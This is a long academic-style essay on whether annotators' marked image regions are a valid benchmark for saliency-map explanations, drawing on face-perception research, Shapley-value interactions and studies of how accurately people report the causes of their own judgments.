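The composite effect shows that one half of a face can interfere with recognition of the other. Tanaka and Farah (1993), in *Parts and Wholes in Face Recognition*, found that the rest of the face can also help people recognize a feature. Twenty students learned the names of six computer-drawn faces. Each face combined one of three pairs of eyes, one of three noses and one of three mouths. Every feature appeared in two faces, so no single feature was enough to identify anyone.

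The students then answered two kinds of question. For "Which is Larry's nose?" they chose between two noses, and for "Which is Larry?" they chose between two whole faces that differed only in the nose. Both questions depend on the same difference, so if people remembered a face as a list of separate features, they should have done equally well on both.

Each of the three experiments compared normal faces with something else that a group of 20 students had learned in the same way. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

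| What the students learned | Correct with the part alone | Correct with the part in its whole |
|---|---|---|
| Normal faces | 62% | 73% |
| Scrambled faces | 71% | 64% |
| Normal faces | 65% | 74% |
| Upside-down faces | 64% | 65% |
| Normal faces | 65% | 77% |
| Houses (doors and windows) | 81% | 79% |

Showing the rest of the face raised accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points, although it was identical in the two options. This is the part-whole effect. A general advantage for tests that look like what people studied does not seem to explain it, because the students had also studied the houses, scrambled faces and upside-down faces as wholes, and seeing the whole did not reliably help with any of them.

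The students still recognised 62% to 65% of the isolated features, well above chance, so they remembered something about the parts. Carey and Diamond offer an analogy from speech. People detect a syllable more readily than the individual sounds in it, even though syllables are made of sounds. A face might likewise be built from parts that are hard to access separately. If so, the part-whole effect is more of a problem for the premise that people can report which parts they used than for the premise that there are parts to report.

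### Features that are easier to judge in isolation

Experiments with unfamiliar faces seem at first to contradict the part-whole effect. In *Contributions of individual face features to face discrimination*, Logan, Gordon and Loffler (2017) used simplified faces, each defined by 37 measurements, that they could make more or less different from an average face. An observer saw a face or a single feature for 110 milliseconds, then picked it out from two alternatives. The researchers measured how much the alternatives had to differ for the observer to choose correctly 75% of the time.

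The observers saw a feature either alone or within an average face, where nothing else varied. The table gives the difference they needed in each condition as a multiple of the difference they needed when all the features of a face varied together. Higher numbers mean a harder task.

| Feature that varied | Shown alone | Shown within a fixed face |
|---|---|---|
| Head shape | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Hairline | 1.08 | 1.74 |
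| Nose | 2.12 | 2.67 |
| Mouth | 3.34 | 2.90 |
| Eyes | 4.07 | 5.94 |
| Eyebrows | 4.47 | 9.94 |

Every feature except the mouth was harder to judge inside a face, and the effect was statistically significant for the hairline, eyes and eyebrows. For the eyebrows, the required difference more than doubled. Not knowing which feature would change does not seem to explain this, because two of the observers did no better when they repeated the task with the name of the feature shown beforehand.

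Logan and colleagues conclude that people combine the features of a face and then have trouble extracting one of them. The study had only four observers, one of them an author. It also compared a face with an empty background, so ordinary visual clutter may account for some of the difficulty. A comparison with upside-down faces would help distinguish the two explanations.

The surrounding face helped the students in the part-whole experiments but hindered these observers because their tasks were different. The students were trying to remember whole faces they had learned, so the rest of Larry's face helped them recall his nose. The observers had not learned any faces and only had to compare shapes they had just seen. In both cases, how well people could use a feature depended on what surrounded it.

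The two studies also ranked the features differently. Tanaka and Farah's students recognised eyes best (80% correct in the first experiment, against 62% for noses and 63% for mouths), while Logan and colleagues' observers had more difficulty judging the eyes than the nose or mouth. This difference is probably mostly due to the pictures. Tanaka and Farah drew eyes of different shapes, whereas the eyes in the simplified faces varied only in position. A researcher who asked which feature matters most would get different answers from the two sets of pictures.

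### The same importance scores from different systems

If parts depend on one another, a list of importance scores omits that dependence even when every score is correct. Suppose a system scores its recognition of a face from 0 (none) to 1 (full). One version needs both the upper and the lower half of the face, and scores 0 if either is missing. In another, each half adds 0.5 regardless of the other. A third scores 1 with either half, and gains nothing from having both.

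Many explanation methods use Shapley values, an idea from game theory for sharing out a result among the parts that produced it. The method reveals the parts one at a time, records how much each one raises the score, and averages over every possible order. With two halves there are only two orders. If v is the system's score for whatever is visible, the upper half's share is

½ × [v(upper) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(lower)]

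The upper half's share is the average of what it adds when revealed first and when revealed second, which is 0.5 in each of the following three cases. If the system needs both halves, the upper half adds 0 when revealed first and 1 when revealed second. If the halves add up independently, it adds 0.5 in either order. If either half is enough, it adds 1 when revealed first and 0 when revealed second. The same calculation applies to the lower half.

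| How the system works | Score with one half | Score with both | Shapley value of each half | Drop when one half is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both halves | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each half adds 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Needs either half | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

A saliency map of these Shapley values would look the same for all three systems. But if someone wore a medical mask, the first system would fail completely, the second would lose half its score, and the third would work as before. The Shapley values correctly divide the total score between the halves of the face, but they do not describe how the halves work together.

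The drop in score when one half is hidden does separate the three systems, but it has other problems. When the system needs both halves, the drops add up to 2, twice the score they are supposed to explain. When either half is enough, both drops are 0, so both halves appear worthless. If the software rescales each map so that its highest value is 1, as is common for heatmaps, the first two systems look the same again.

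Researchers can record the dependence directly by adding a number for the interaction, v(both) − v(upper) − v(lower) + v(nothing). It is 1 when the system needs both halves, 0 when their contributions simply add, and −1 when either half is enough. Such numbers can be computed for a model, although a grid of 100 cells has 4,950 pairs, plus all the larger groups. A human rationale contains nothing to compare them with, because the annotator marked individual cells, not combinations.

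The person marking the face could also recognise it in any of these three ways. Someone who needs both halves would mark both, and so would someone for whom each half helps a little. Someone who could recognise the face from either half might mark one or both, or might mark neither if following Chiang and Lee's instruction to mark only what would lower their confidence if removed. If the person marks both halves, a map that highlights both gets a perfect overlap score, even if the person needed both and the model needed only one.

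### What "holistic" means and how to measure it

How much trouble this causes depends on how strongly the parts of a face affect how people perceive one another part, which psychologists disagree about. Part of the disagreement is over the word "holistic". Tanaka and Farah define a holistic representation as one with no internal parts, though they regard this as a matter of degree. Carey and Diamond point out that Farah, Tanaka and a colleague also used the word to mean that the spatial relations among the parts matter more than the parts themselves. These are different claims, since a representation must have parts for there to be relations among them. Behrmann, Richler and colleagues (2015) conclude that people process faces holistically, but probably not using a single, unified template.

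Measuring the composite effect is a further problem. Naming tasks work only with faces that people already know, so researchers often use a matching task instead. Hole (1994) used one in *Configurational factors in the perception of unfamiliar faces* to extend the composite effect to strangers' faces. In the usual version, participants see two composites whose bottom halves always differ and say whether the top halves are the same. If the halves of each composite fuse, identical top halves look different, and participants make more mistakes when the halves are aligned than when they are misaligned. But *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces* (2025) describes an objection to relying on accuracy in this task, which is that people may become readier to answer "different" without any change in what they see.

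A newer version, called the complete design, includes trials with identical bottom halves so that researchers can separate this bias from perception. Critics reply that it measures the wrong thing, because participants who clearly see that the top halves match and the bottom halves differ may still be slowed by the conflict between the two answers. *Looking at the upper facial half* (2023) avoids the complete design because that design produces similar effects with upside-down faces and with objects. Murphy and colleagues report that people's scores on the two versions do not correlate, so researchers who use different versions may be studying different abilities.

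This dispute bears on whether a face can be divided into important parts. If the effect is only a conflict between two answers, people could perceive the top and bottom halves separately, and an annotator could in principle give each its own weight. If the halves fuse in perception, there may be no separate weights to give. The original naming experiment favours fusion, because a misaligned bottom half still suggests a competing name but interferes much less than an aligned one. The complete design may well also measure some conflict between answers.

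Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *A composite face effect for vertically divided faces*, joined the left and right halves of different people's faces and found an effect about as large as the one for top and bottom halves. The effect was smaller when participants did not have to attend to a particular half. How much the perception of one half depends on the other therefore varies with the task, and asking people to concentrate on one part of a face may itself change how they perceive it.

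### The case for parts and against distances

Burton, Schweinberger and colleagues (2015), in *Arguments against a 'configural processing' account of familiar face recognition*, give strong reasons to doubt that we recognize people we know by the distances between their features, such as the gap between nose and mouth. Many psychologists have explained face recognition by these distances, an explanation called the configural account. If that account were right, a good human rationale might be a list of measurements, such as the distance between the eyes or the length of the upper lip.

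Burton and colleagues' simplest evidence is that stretching a photograph to twice its height changes nearly all the distances and proportions between facial features but does not make a familiar face slower or harder to recognise. A photographic negative preserves every distance but makes recognition much harder. They also measured photographs of well-known people and found that the distances varied as much between pictures of one person as between different people. No proponent of the account has specified a set of distances that would be enough to recognise a face.

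In a further experiment, viewers saw faces that were too wide or too tall and resized them until they looked right. If people recognize familiar faces by their proportions, viewers who knew a face should have resized it more accurately than viewers who didn't. They were no more accurate, though viewers did resize familiar company logos more accurately than unfamiliar ones.

When researchers separate a face's shape from its surface, meaning its colouring, shading and skin texture, people tend to identify it by the surface. This creates another problem for human rationales, because colouring and skin texture cover the whole face. An annotator can easily draw a box around a nose, but even an annotator who knew they had recognised someone by colouring and texture could only mark the whole face, and a reader would learn almost nothing from that about what mattered.

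All of this is compatible with holistic processing, which Burton and colleagues explicitly accept. They call the composite effect one of the most compelling pieces of evidence for it. They also suggest that perception may combine components that each carry information from across the whole face. A face could then be divided into weighted components, even though nobody could mark them as separate regions.

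Logan and colleagues' own measurements more strongly support the importance of individual features. Observers judged an isolated head shape about as well as a face in which everything varied, so they seem to have gained nothing from the eyes, nose and mouth once they had the outline. In *From individual features to full faces*, a follow-up with the same number of observers, Logan, Gordon and Loffler (2019) tested the nose, mouth, eyes and eyebrows as a group. Observers needed a difference 2.41 times as large as for a full face, compared with 2.12 times for the nose alone, so the four features together were no better than the nose, the best single feature.

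In the follow-up, there was also a limit to how much the parts of a face interfered with one another. The inner features as a group were no harder to judge when placed inside a fixed outline, and the outline was no harder to judge when placed around fixed inner features. Logan and colleagues infer that people process the inside and outside of a face independently. If they are right, an annotator could reasonably give separate weights to the inner features as a group and to the outline, but not to each eyebrow. However, Logan and colleagues cite other researchers who found larger gains from combining inner features, so the size of that gain is still uncertain.

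These measurements come from strangers' faces and a task that rewards comparing shapes. People perceive familiar faces differently. *Are We Face Experts?* (Young and Burton, 2018) describes a task in which people sorted 40 photographs of two strangers by identity. Their most common answer was that the photographs showed nine people. People who know a face easily recognise it across such changes in lighting, pose and expression. Murphy and colleagues add that people often match strangers by hair and face shape but are better at using the eyes, nose and mouth of someone they know. Researchers who collect rationales for a face matcher should therefore record whether the annotators knew the people in the pictures, since the same annotator might reasonably mark different regions for a friend and for a stranger.

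### Beyond faces

In Tanaka and Farah's experiments, people recognised doors and windows as easily alone as in their houses, so the problem does not apply equally to every picture. A rationale that lists parts may be a fair approximation for many everyday objects. But faces are not the only exception. Carey and Diamond describe their earlier finding that experts on sporting dogs have as much trouble with upside-down dogs as everyone has with upside-down faces, while novices do not. Inversion effects have more than one possible cause, so this does not prove that the experts see each dog as a whole, but it suggests that long experience can change how people perceive a category.

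Medical images are the most important case, because researchers often use radiologists' outlines to score saliency maps. Evans, Georgian-Smith and colleagues (2013), in *The Gist of the Abnormal*, showed radiologists mammograms for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. The radiologists rated how abnormal each one seemed, then tried to mark the abnormality on a blank outline of the image. Their ratings distinguished abnormal mammograms from normal ones at a level equivalent to about 69% correct, where guessing would give 50%, but their marks were no more accurate than chance.

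Seeing the lesion and forgetting its position probably doesn't fully explain their performance. In a 2016 follow-up, Evans and colleagues showed radiologists images of only the healthy breast of women who had cancer in the other one. The radiologists still did better than chance, although the images contained no lesion. Some sign of the disease must have been present in tissue that a radiologist would not normally outline.

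If a classifier used this diffuse sign, an accurate saliency map would spread across the tissue and score badly against an outline of the lesion, even though the classifier had relied on the same information as the radiologist's first impression. The outline would still justify the diagnosis well, because it shows where the cancer is. It would also fairly describe much of a normal reading, in which radiologists have time to search the image and find the lesion. It would omit only what they sensed before searching, which has no location they could mark.

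When a face is processed holistically, its parts still matter, but the importance of each depends on the other parts and on the task. An annotator's list of weighted parts can therefore be accurate for one comparison and misleading for another, even when the parts are the same.

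## How well people can report the causes of their own judgments

Even if a judgment rests on a few separate parts of a picture, an annotator may be mistaken about which parts. The argument for overlap scores assumes that people's introspective reports, meaning their statements about what caused their own judgments, are mostly true. Psychologists have argued about how accurate such reports are since the 1970s, mainly by studying everyday choices and opinions. These are easier to test than perception because an experimenter can change one detail, measure whether it alters what people choose, and then ask them whether it did.

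### Explanations built from common knowledge

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often cannot report what influenced their judgments, and that even their correct reports do not come from observing their own minds. In one experiment, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

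Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that Maier had published in 1931. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the hint. Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that other trials had shown did not help. All of them credited this useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

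According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their judgments by inferring what would plausibly cause them, using theories shared within their culture. For example, someone might say they preferred a stocking because of its knit rather than its place on a table, since only the knit seems a plausible reason. This inference may feel just like introspection.

If that is right, outsiders with the same theories should give the same answers. Nisbett and Bellows had women read a long application for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who had not read an application, predicted the effects from brief descriptions of the facts.

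| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate about what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where the culture has clear rules about what should count, but inaccurate about the other judgments. Outsiders gave much the same answers in every case. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. The experiment only weakly supports a general conclusion, because each correlation compares group averages over only five facts. Some readers could have known well what influenced their judgments without affecting the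 averages much.

The proposed standard is still good, and researchers could easily apply it to images. They could give a second group only the word "snake" and ask which part of a snake people use to recognise it. If this group says "the head", a shared theory would be enough to explain why ClickMe players consistently painted snakes' heads, whether or not anybody recognises snakes by the head.

Nisbett and Wilson also listed influences that people are especially likely to miss. A question about an object draws attention to the object's properties and away from its surroundings, so an annotator who recognised a boat partly from the water may well mark only the boat. People also rarely cite the absence of something, such as the missing lung pattern that helps radiologists detect a collapsed lung. Pooling annotations would not remove these errors, since annotators are likely to share them.

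Nisbett and Wilson (1977) acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. To avoid looking foolish, some shoppers may have denied that an item's position affected their choice. The studies also could not show that people would still misreport the causes of their judgments if someone coached them or interrupted them while they were judging.

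### Reasons for a choice nobody made

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which people explained choices they had not made. Participants looked at two photographs of young women and chose the more attractive face. An independent group had judged the two faces equally attractive, according to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*. Participants then looked at the chosen photograph again and gave reasons for their choice. On some trials the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, so participants explained a preference for the face they had turned down.

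Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers included those mentioned afterwards. On the other trials, they gave reasons for choosing a face they had not chosen. The researchers call this choice blindness. The British Psychological Society reported that explanations of real and swapped choices did not differ in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. Johansson told the society that later interviews had ruled out that people noticed the swap but were afraid to say so.

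The result does not depend on the faces being well matched. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, swapped jams and teas instead, and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when cinnamon-apple jam was swapped with bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half. The Lund researchers saw their experiments as a way to revive a neglected question. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, remark that Nisbett and Wilson's article is perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme had continued its work.

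If someone rejects a photograph of a face with earrings, is then shown it as their choice, and says they chose it for the earrings, the earrings cannot have caused the choice. This does not show that people also invent reasons when the photographs are not swapped, because they might remember the real reason on ordinary trials and make one up only when the photograph in front of them contradicts it. But explanations on swapped and ordinary trials were equally detailed and confident, so neither detail nor confidence is a sign that a report is true.

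The experiment closely resembles how researchers collect rationales. The annotators in all five image collections described earlier knew the answer before they marked anything. Choice blindness suggests that people could mark convincing evidence for a label they would not have chosen themselves, and feel they were explaining their own judgment.

### Putting a face into words

Explaining a judgment may also interfere with it. In 1990 Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a simulated bank robbery. Some then described the robber in words, while others listed US states and their capitals. Those who had described the robber were 25% worse at picking him out of a line-up, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing.

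Later studies suggested that the effect was much smaller, so many laboratories repeated the experiment to a common plan. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, confirmed the effect but found that its size depended heavily on timing. People who described the robber straight after the video were 4% less likely to identify him than people who had not described him. People who waited 20 minutes before describing him were 16% less likely.

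These participants described what a face looked like, not why they recognised it, so the experiment doesn't test whether introspective reports are true. It does suggest that people recognise faces using information that their descriptions leave out, since otherwise describing a face shouldn't make it harder to recognise. This harm is less likely for annotators who mark a picture while looking at it, because they don't need to remember it. Even so, a researcher who wants both a label and a rationale would be wise to collect the label first.

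### A standards institute's verdict

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies this literature to explainable AI. Its four principles are that a system should give an explanation, users should understand the explanation, the explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output, and the system should operate only within the limits of its knowledge. The report also examines how well people meet these principles when they explain their own decisions, and concludes that their explanations are "largely unreliable".

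The main problem with people's explanations of their own judgments is accuracy. Phillips and colleagues cite choice blindness, evidence that people decide first and find reasons afterwards, and studies in which people were wrong about which facial features they use to identify someone. They add that skills become more automatic with experience and so harder to put into words, and that having to explain a decision can make the decision worse. People are better at recognising the limits of their knowledge, since their confidence in a decision predicts better than chance whether it is right.

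If human explanations are often inaccurate, they are a questionable standard for judging whether machine explanations are accurate. It is still fair to compare the two, and NIST wanted human explanations as a baseline for machines.

The verdict is too broad, however. Some of its evidence has little to do with whether people's reasons are true. For example, the report cites a finding that neural signs of a decision can appear up to 10 seconds before the person is aware of deciding. A person who becomes aware of a decision late could still describe its causes correctly. The report also groups all decisions together, although people report some kinds much better than others.

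### What people can remember attending to

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, set out when people's reports should be accurate. In their account, short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to and loses them within seconds if attention shifts. People can report what is in it at the time, or later if it passed into long-term memory and the question helps them retrieve it. If they never attended to something, they have no memory of it and can only infer an answer when pressed.

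Under good conditions, reports can match behaviour almost perfectly. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which participants stated the rule they were following on each trial. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would.

They mainly object that the questions in the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed did not prompt people to consult their memories. Some questions were asked too late. Others, such as why a participant had taken more electric shock than average, led people to speculate. Still others required information that no one could have remembered. Participants cannot remember the result of a comparison between two groups who saw different things, because only the experimenter made that comparison. Nor can they remember how they would have reacted under different conditions.

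Chiang and Lee's annotators agreed most on film reviews when they were told to mark the words whose removal would lower their confidence. But they had already read the reviews with those words included, so they had to predict the effect of removing them. Nisbett and Wilson found that such predictions can be badly wrong. They gave students a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns, and 86% of those whose version described the baby's messy crib said that the description had increased the emotional impact. Students whose version left it out were just as moved. Chiang and Lee's annotators may therefore have agreed partly because they shared a theory about which words ought to matter, which makes their agreement weaker support for the instruction than it seemed earlier.

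Ericsson and Simon also defend the participants in the cord experiment. Everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint, and those who did not mention it said the solution had come in a single step. This fits the idea that people can report a hint if it gave them an intermediate thought, but it doesn't explain why the people who saw both hints credited the wrong one.

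Critics and defenders of verbal reports disagree less than it seems, and they hardly disagree about perception. Nisbett and Wilson, who are critics, thought it would be absurd to ask people how far they had relied on converging lines to judge depth. Ericsson and Simon, two leading defenders, say that people generally recognise familiar faces, words and objects without storing the features they used in short-term memory. So even on the defenders' account, an annotator who recognises a friend at a glance usually has no record of which features they used.

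Practice makes this worse, because steps that a novice takes one at a time become automatic and experts stop noticing them. But experts can also draw on what they were taught. Nisbett and Wilson noticed that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could say, at least roughly, how much weight they gave to different evidence, and suggested that they were remembering rules from their training. A radiologist could likewise name the textbook signs of a disease and be right about every scan where they had followed the textbook. If these reports were used to judge machine explanations, it would hardly matter that their accuracy came from training rather than introspection. The reports would be wrong when the radiologist had relied on something learned from experience that the textbook leaves out, such as the diffuse signs of cancer in a mammogram.

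Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Duncker's remark that a record of someone's thoughts is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. Yet when overlap is scored, a method that highlights a region the annotator left unmarked loses precision, as though the annotator had declared the region irrelevant. Its recall does not fall, so recall is the safer measure where people did attend to what they marked, although it is easily inflated.

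### Homes, films and schools

The best recent evidence for self-knowledge comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, they reported how much they had cared about each attribute.

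The researchers worked out the real weights from the choices. In the standard model, the value of an option is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the option's score on one attribute and each w is the weight that the person gives to it. The fitted weights are those that best predict which options the person chose. Many people simplify the task, for instance by looking at a single attribute, so the researchers fitted simpler models too. They then calculated, for each participant, the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones.

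They also recruited observers, who each saw all of one participant's choices, estimated that person's weights, and earned a bonus for accuracy. These observers were a harder standard to beat than the outsiders in the job-application study, who had only a description of the facts.

| Choices | Average correlation | Without people who used a single attribute | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same set for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
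| Homes, new set for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

People knew their own weights well, and better than observers did, which meets the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed. The result also surprised decision scientists. When Morris and colleagues described the study with homes to 147 of them, the average guess for the correlation was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

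The participants' advantage may not come from introspection in the strict sense. A person might know that they hate small homes and infer that size must have mattered. Morris and colleagues found that observers similar to the participant in age and background did no better than other observers. This is only weak evidence against this explanation, because people can know a lot about themselves that their demographics don't reveal. As with the radiologist, whether the knowledge is correct matters more for an answer key than where it came from.

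Participants were less accurate in reporting how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their overall method, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. This is a problem for improving rationales of faces by also asking how the parts work together, since people may know which parts mattered to them better than how they combined them.

Accuracy also varied from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured explained the variation. Questionnaires about self-insight did not predict accuracy either, so a project cannot use them to find its most self-aware annotators.

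Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar task. In one experiment, 202 parents of teenagers made 14 choices, each among three imaginary high schools described by seven attributes, such as graduation rate and test results. The parents then rated how important each attribute was to them, and separately stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on it. The weights fitted to the parents' choices correlated with the importance ratings at an average of only 0.39, and with the stated percentages at 0.54.

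Fourteen choices are too few to estimate seven weights precisely, so even perfect self-knowledge would not produce a correlation of 1. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated parents who chose exactly according to their stated percentages, the correlation was 0.77. The correlation for real parents was well below that. But the stated percentages and the fitted weights predicted the same school in about 84% of the choices, so Cash and Oppenheimer go too far in concluding that people did not know how much weight they had placed on the attributes.

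Cash and Oppenheimer's correlations also measure something different from those of Morris and colleagues. Morris and colleagues compared the nine weights within each person, while Cash and Oppenheimer compared the weights for each attribute across people. In the invented example below, three parents choose schools by three attributes. Each cell gives the fitted weight and then the stated one, as percentages.

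| | Graduation rate | Test results | Parents' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 40, 60 | 35, 25 | 25, 15 |
| Parent B | 50, 50 | 30, 30 | 20, 20 |
| Parent C | 60, 40 | 25, 35 | 15, 25 |

The correlations along each row average 0.92, because all three parents know that the graduation rate matters most to them and the other parents' ratings matter least. The correlations down each column are all −1, because Parent A claims to care more about the graduation rate than Parent C does but actually cares less. The same answers can suggest excellent or very poor self-knowledge depending on the direction of the calculation, so 0.39 and 0.80 are not competing estimates of the same ability.

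An overlap score resembles the calculation along the rows, since it compares the parts of one picture with each other. That calculation is also the easier one to do well on without self-knowledge. If everybody correctly believes that eyes matter most in a face, everybody will score well, including people who have never thought about how they recognise anyone. Morris and colleagues could separate self-knowledge from common knowledge only because they had observers. Projects that collect rationales for images could recruit observers too.

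### From tables of attributes to perception

The experiments with homes and films made judgments easier to report. The experimenters described each option by nine named attributes. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice and were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. They could then report their judgments by rating the same attributes they had read about. In the experiments with stockings and cords, nobody had pointed out the influence that mattered.

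How soon people report their reasons seems to matter less than whether they have something to report. Ericsson and Simon are surely right that memories fade and it is best to ask at once. But the shoppers answered immediately and were still wrong. The people choosing homes were mostly right even after at least 12 minutes of choices. They had used the same few attributes repeatedly, so they did not need to remember any particular choice.

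Recognising a face has almost none of these advantages. It happens quickly, nobody supplies a list of features, and much of what distinguishes one face from another has no name. Viewers also process faces holistically, so they may never have had separate impressions of the parts. Morris and colleagues give early visual processing as an example of something people cannot report, and they think it plausible that people are less aware of attributes that a task presents less explicitly. Their correlations are therefore only weak evidence that people can say which parts of a face they used. Researchers have tested this ability directly by comparing reported with measured use of facial features.

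The inference is stronger for some visual tasks than for others. Someone who spends a minute comparing two passport photographs, checking the ears, then the hairline, then a mole, is doing something much more like choosing a home. They are attending to features they can name, and could probably report afterwards which ones they checked. But they might have formed an impression in the first half-second and spent the rest of the minute finding support for it.

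### Whether justifications avoid the problem

Defenders of human rationales can answer nearly all of this by saying that annotators were justifying labels, not reporting causes. A participant who defends the wrong photograph by praising the earrings has misreported why they made their choice, but may still have given a good reason to find that face attractive. The NIST report is also compatible with this reading, since its principle of accuracy does not cover the quality or coherence of an explanation.

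Treating rationales as justifications rather than reports of causes answers the evidence about introspection, but it does not make the rationales correct. An annotator who wrongly believes that eyes are the best evidence of identity will mark the eyes whether asked what supports the label or what they used to choose it. A shared theory can mislead a whole panel on either question. Researchers can, however, test a justification on new viewers, as they did for VQA-HAT and ClickMe, while no such test exists for a claim about what one annotator used during a single glance.

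A person's rationale may show what they think would convince others rather than what caused their judgment. Suppose two photographs show the same man, who has a small scar on his chin. His cousin recognises him instantly from the face as a whole but, when asked for a rationale, marks the scar because it would convince anybody. If a face matcher's saliency map covers the whole face, it will score badly against that rationale. The low score shows that the map does not pick out the most persuasive evidence, but not that the matcher relies on different features from the cousin.

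Annotators asked to mark the "important" parts could take this as a request for either a report of what they used or a justification of their judgment. The parents choosing schools faced a similar ambiguity. Their ratings of how important each attribute was to them matched their choices less closely than their statements of what they had used did, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A single dataset may therefore mix reports from some annotators with justifications from others, with no way to tell which are which. A researcher who responds to doubts about introspection by calling the rationales justifications, but then cites a model's agreement with them as a sign that it perceives faces as people do, is treating the same rationales as both justifications and reports.

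## Reported and measured use of facial features

Someone comparing two photographs of faces might rely on the eyes, report relying on the mouth, and overlook the ears, which would have shown the correct answer. The premise that people can report what they used fails in this case because the person used the eyes but named the mouth. Overlooking the ears is a separate mistake. The ears are a diagnostic feature, meaning one that helps to reach the correct answer, and a person can miss a diagnostic feature while accurately reporting what they used instead.

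Researchers often cite findings about diagnostic features as evidence about self-knowledge. To judge such a finding, readers need to know whether the experiment measured which features people say they use, which they actually use, or which would be most useful to them.

### Measuring use without asking

The Bubbles method, which Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns introduced in 2001, hides most of a picture to measure which parts people use. On each trial, a computer covers a face except for a few small holes at random places, and the participant says whose face it is. The computer usually adjusts the number of holes so that the participant is right about three-quarters of the time, since someone who was always right or always guessing would provide no information. After hundreds or thousands of trials, the researcher compares accuracy when each part of the face was visible with accuracy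 when it was hidden.

The invented results below come from 1,000 trials, 730 of which ended in a correct answer.

| Part of the face | Correct when visible | Correct when covered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 340 of 400 (85%) | 390 of 600 (65%) | 20 points |
| Chin | 292 of 400 (73%) | 438 of 600 (73%) | 0 points |

The holes fall at random, so on average the trials with a visible left eye differ from the others only in that respect. The 20-point difference is therefore an effect of seeing the eye, whatever the participant believes about it. Repeating the calculation for every location produces a map of these effects across the whole face. Researchers can also split the picture into coarse shapes and fine detail, and open separate holes in each to find out which people use.

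Because the method usually scores correct answers, a feature appears on the map only if people use it and it helps them. Somebody who relied on a hairstyle that misled them as often as it helped would get a map with nothing over the hair. Like a set of Shapley values, a map of single locations may also look the same for somebody who needs both halves of a face and somebody who needs only one. A researcher can tell the two people apart by comparing trials that showed both halves with trials that showed only one, but with many locations this takes far more data.

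Bubbles also shows faces in an unusual way, through holes. *Holistic and featural processing's link to face recognition varies by individual* (2023) compares recognition of whole faces with recognition through a moving aperture, which disrupts holistic processing but leaves the features intact. People were less accurate with the aperture. A Bubbles map may therefore describe how people recognise fragments of faces better than how they recognise whole faces.

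Reverse correlation uses random noise instead of random holes. The experimenter shows the same blurred face many times, each time under a different pattern of light and dark speckles, and asks the participant whether it is person A or person B. Because the face stays the same, any change in the answer comes from the speckles or from guessing. The experimenter then averages the speckle patterns from the "A" trials and subtracts the average from the "B" trials. The resulting image shows what pushed the participant towards A, such as darker patches over the eyebrows. No answer is right or wrong, so the method can detect a feature that influences people's answers without making them more accurate, which Bubbles would miss. It also needs thousands of trials, and simple averaging again misses combinations, such as dark eyebrows that suggest A only when the lips look thin.

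Eye tracking does not require altering the picture, but people can use what they are not looking at directly. Sonia Fernandez, writing for the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes experiments in which most people looked just below the eyes to identify a face, and did worse when they had to look elsewhere, such as at the mouth. From just below the eyes, a person can take in both the fine detail around the eyes and the larger shapes of the mouth. A gaze map can therefore mark the tops of the cheeks when the person is using the eyes and mouth.

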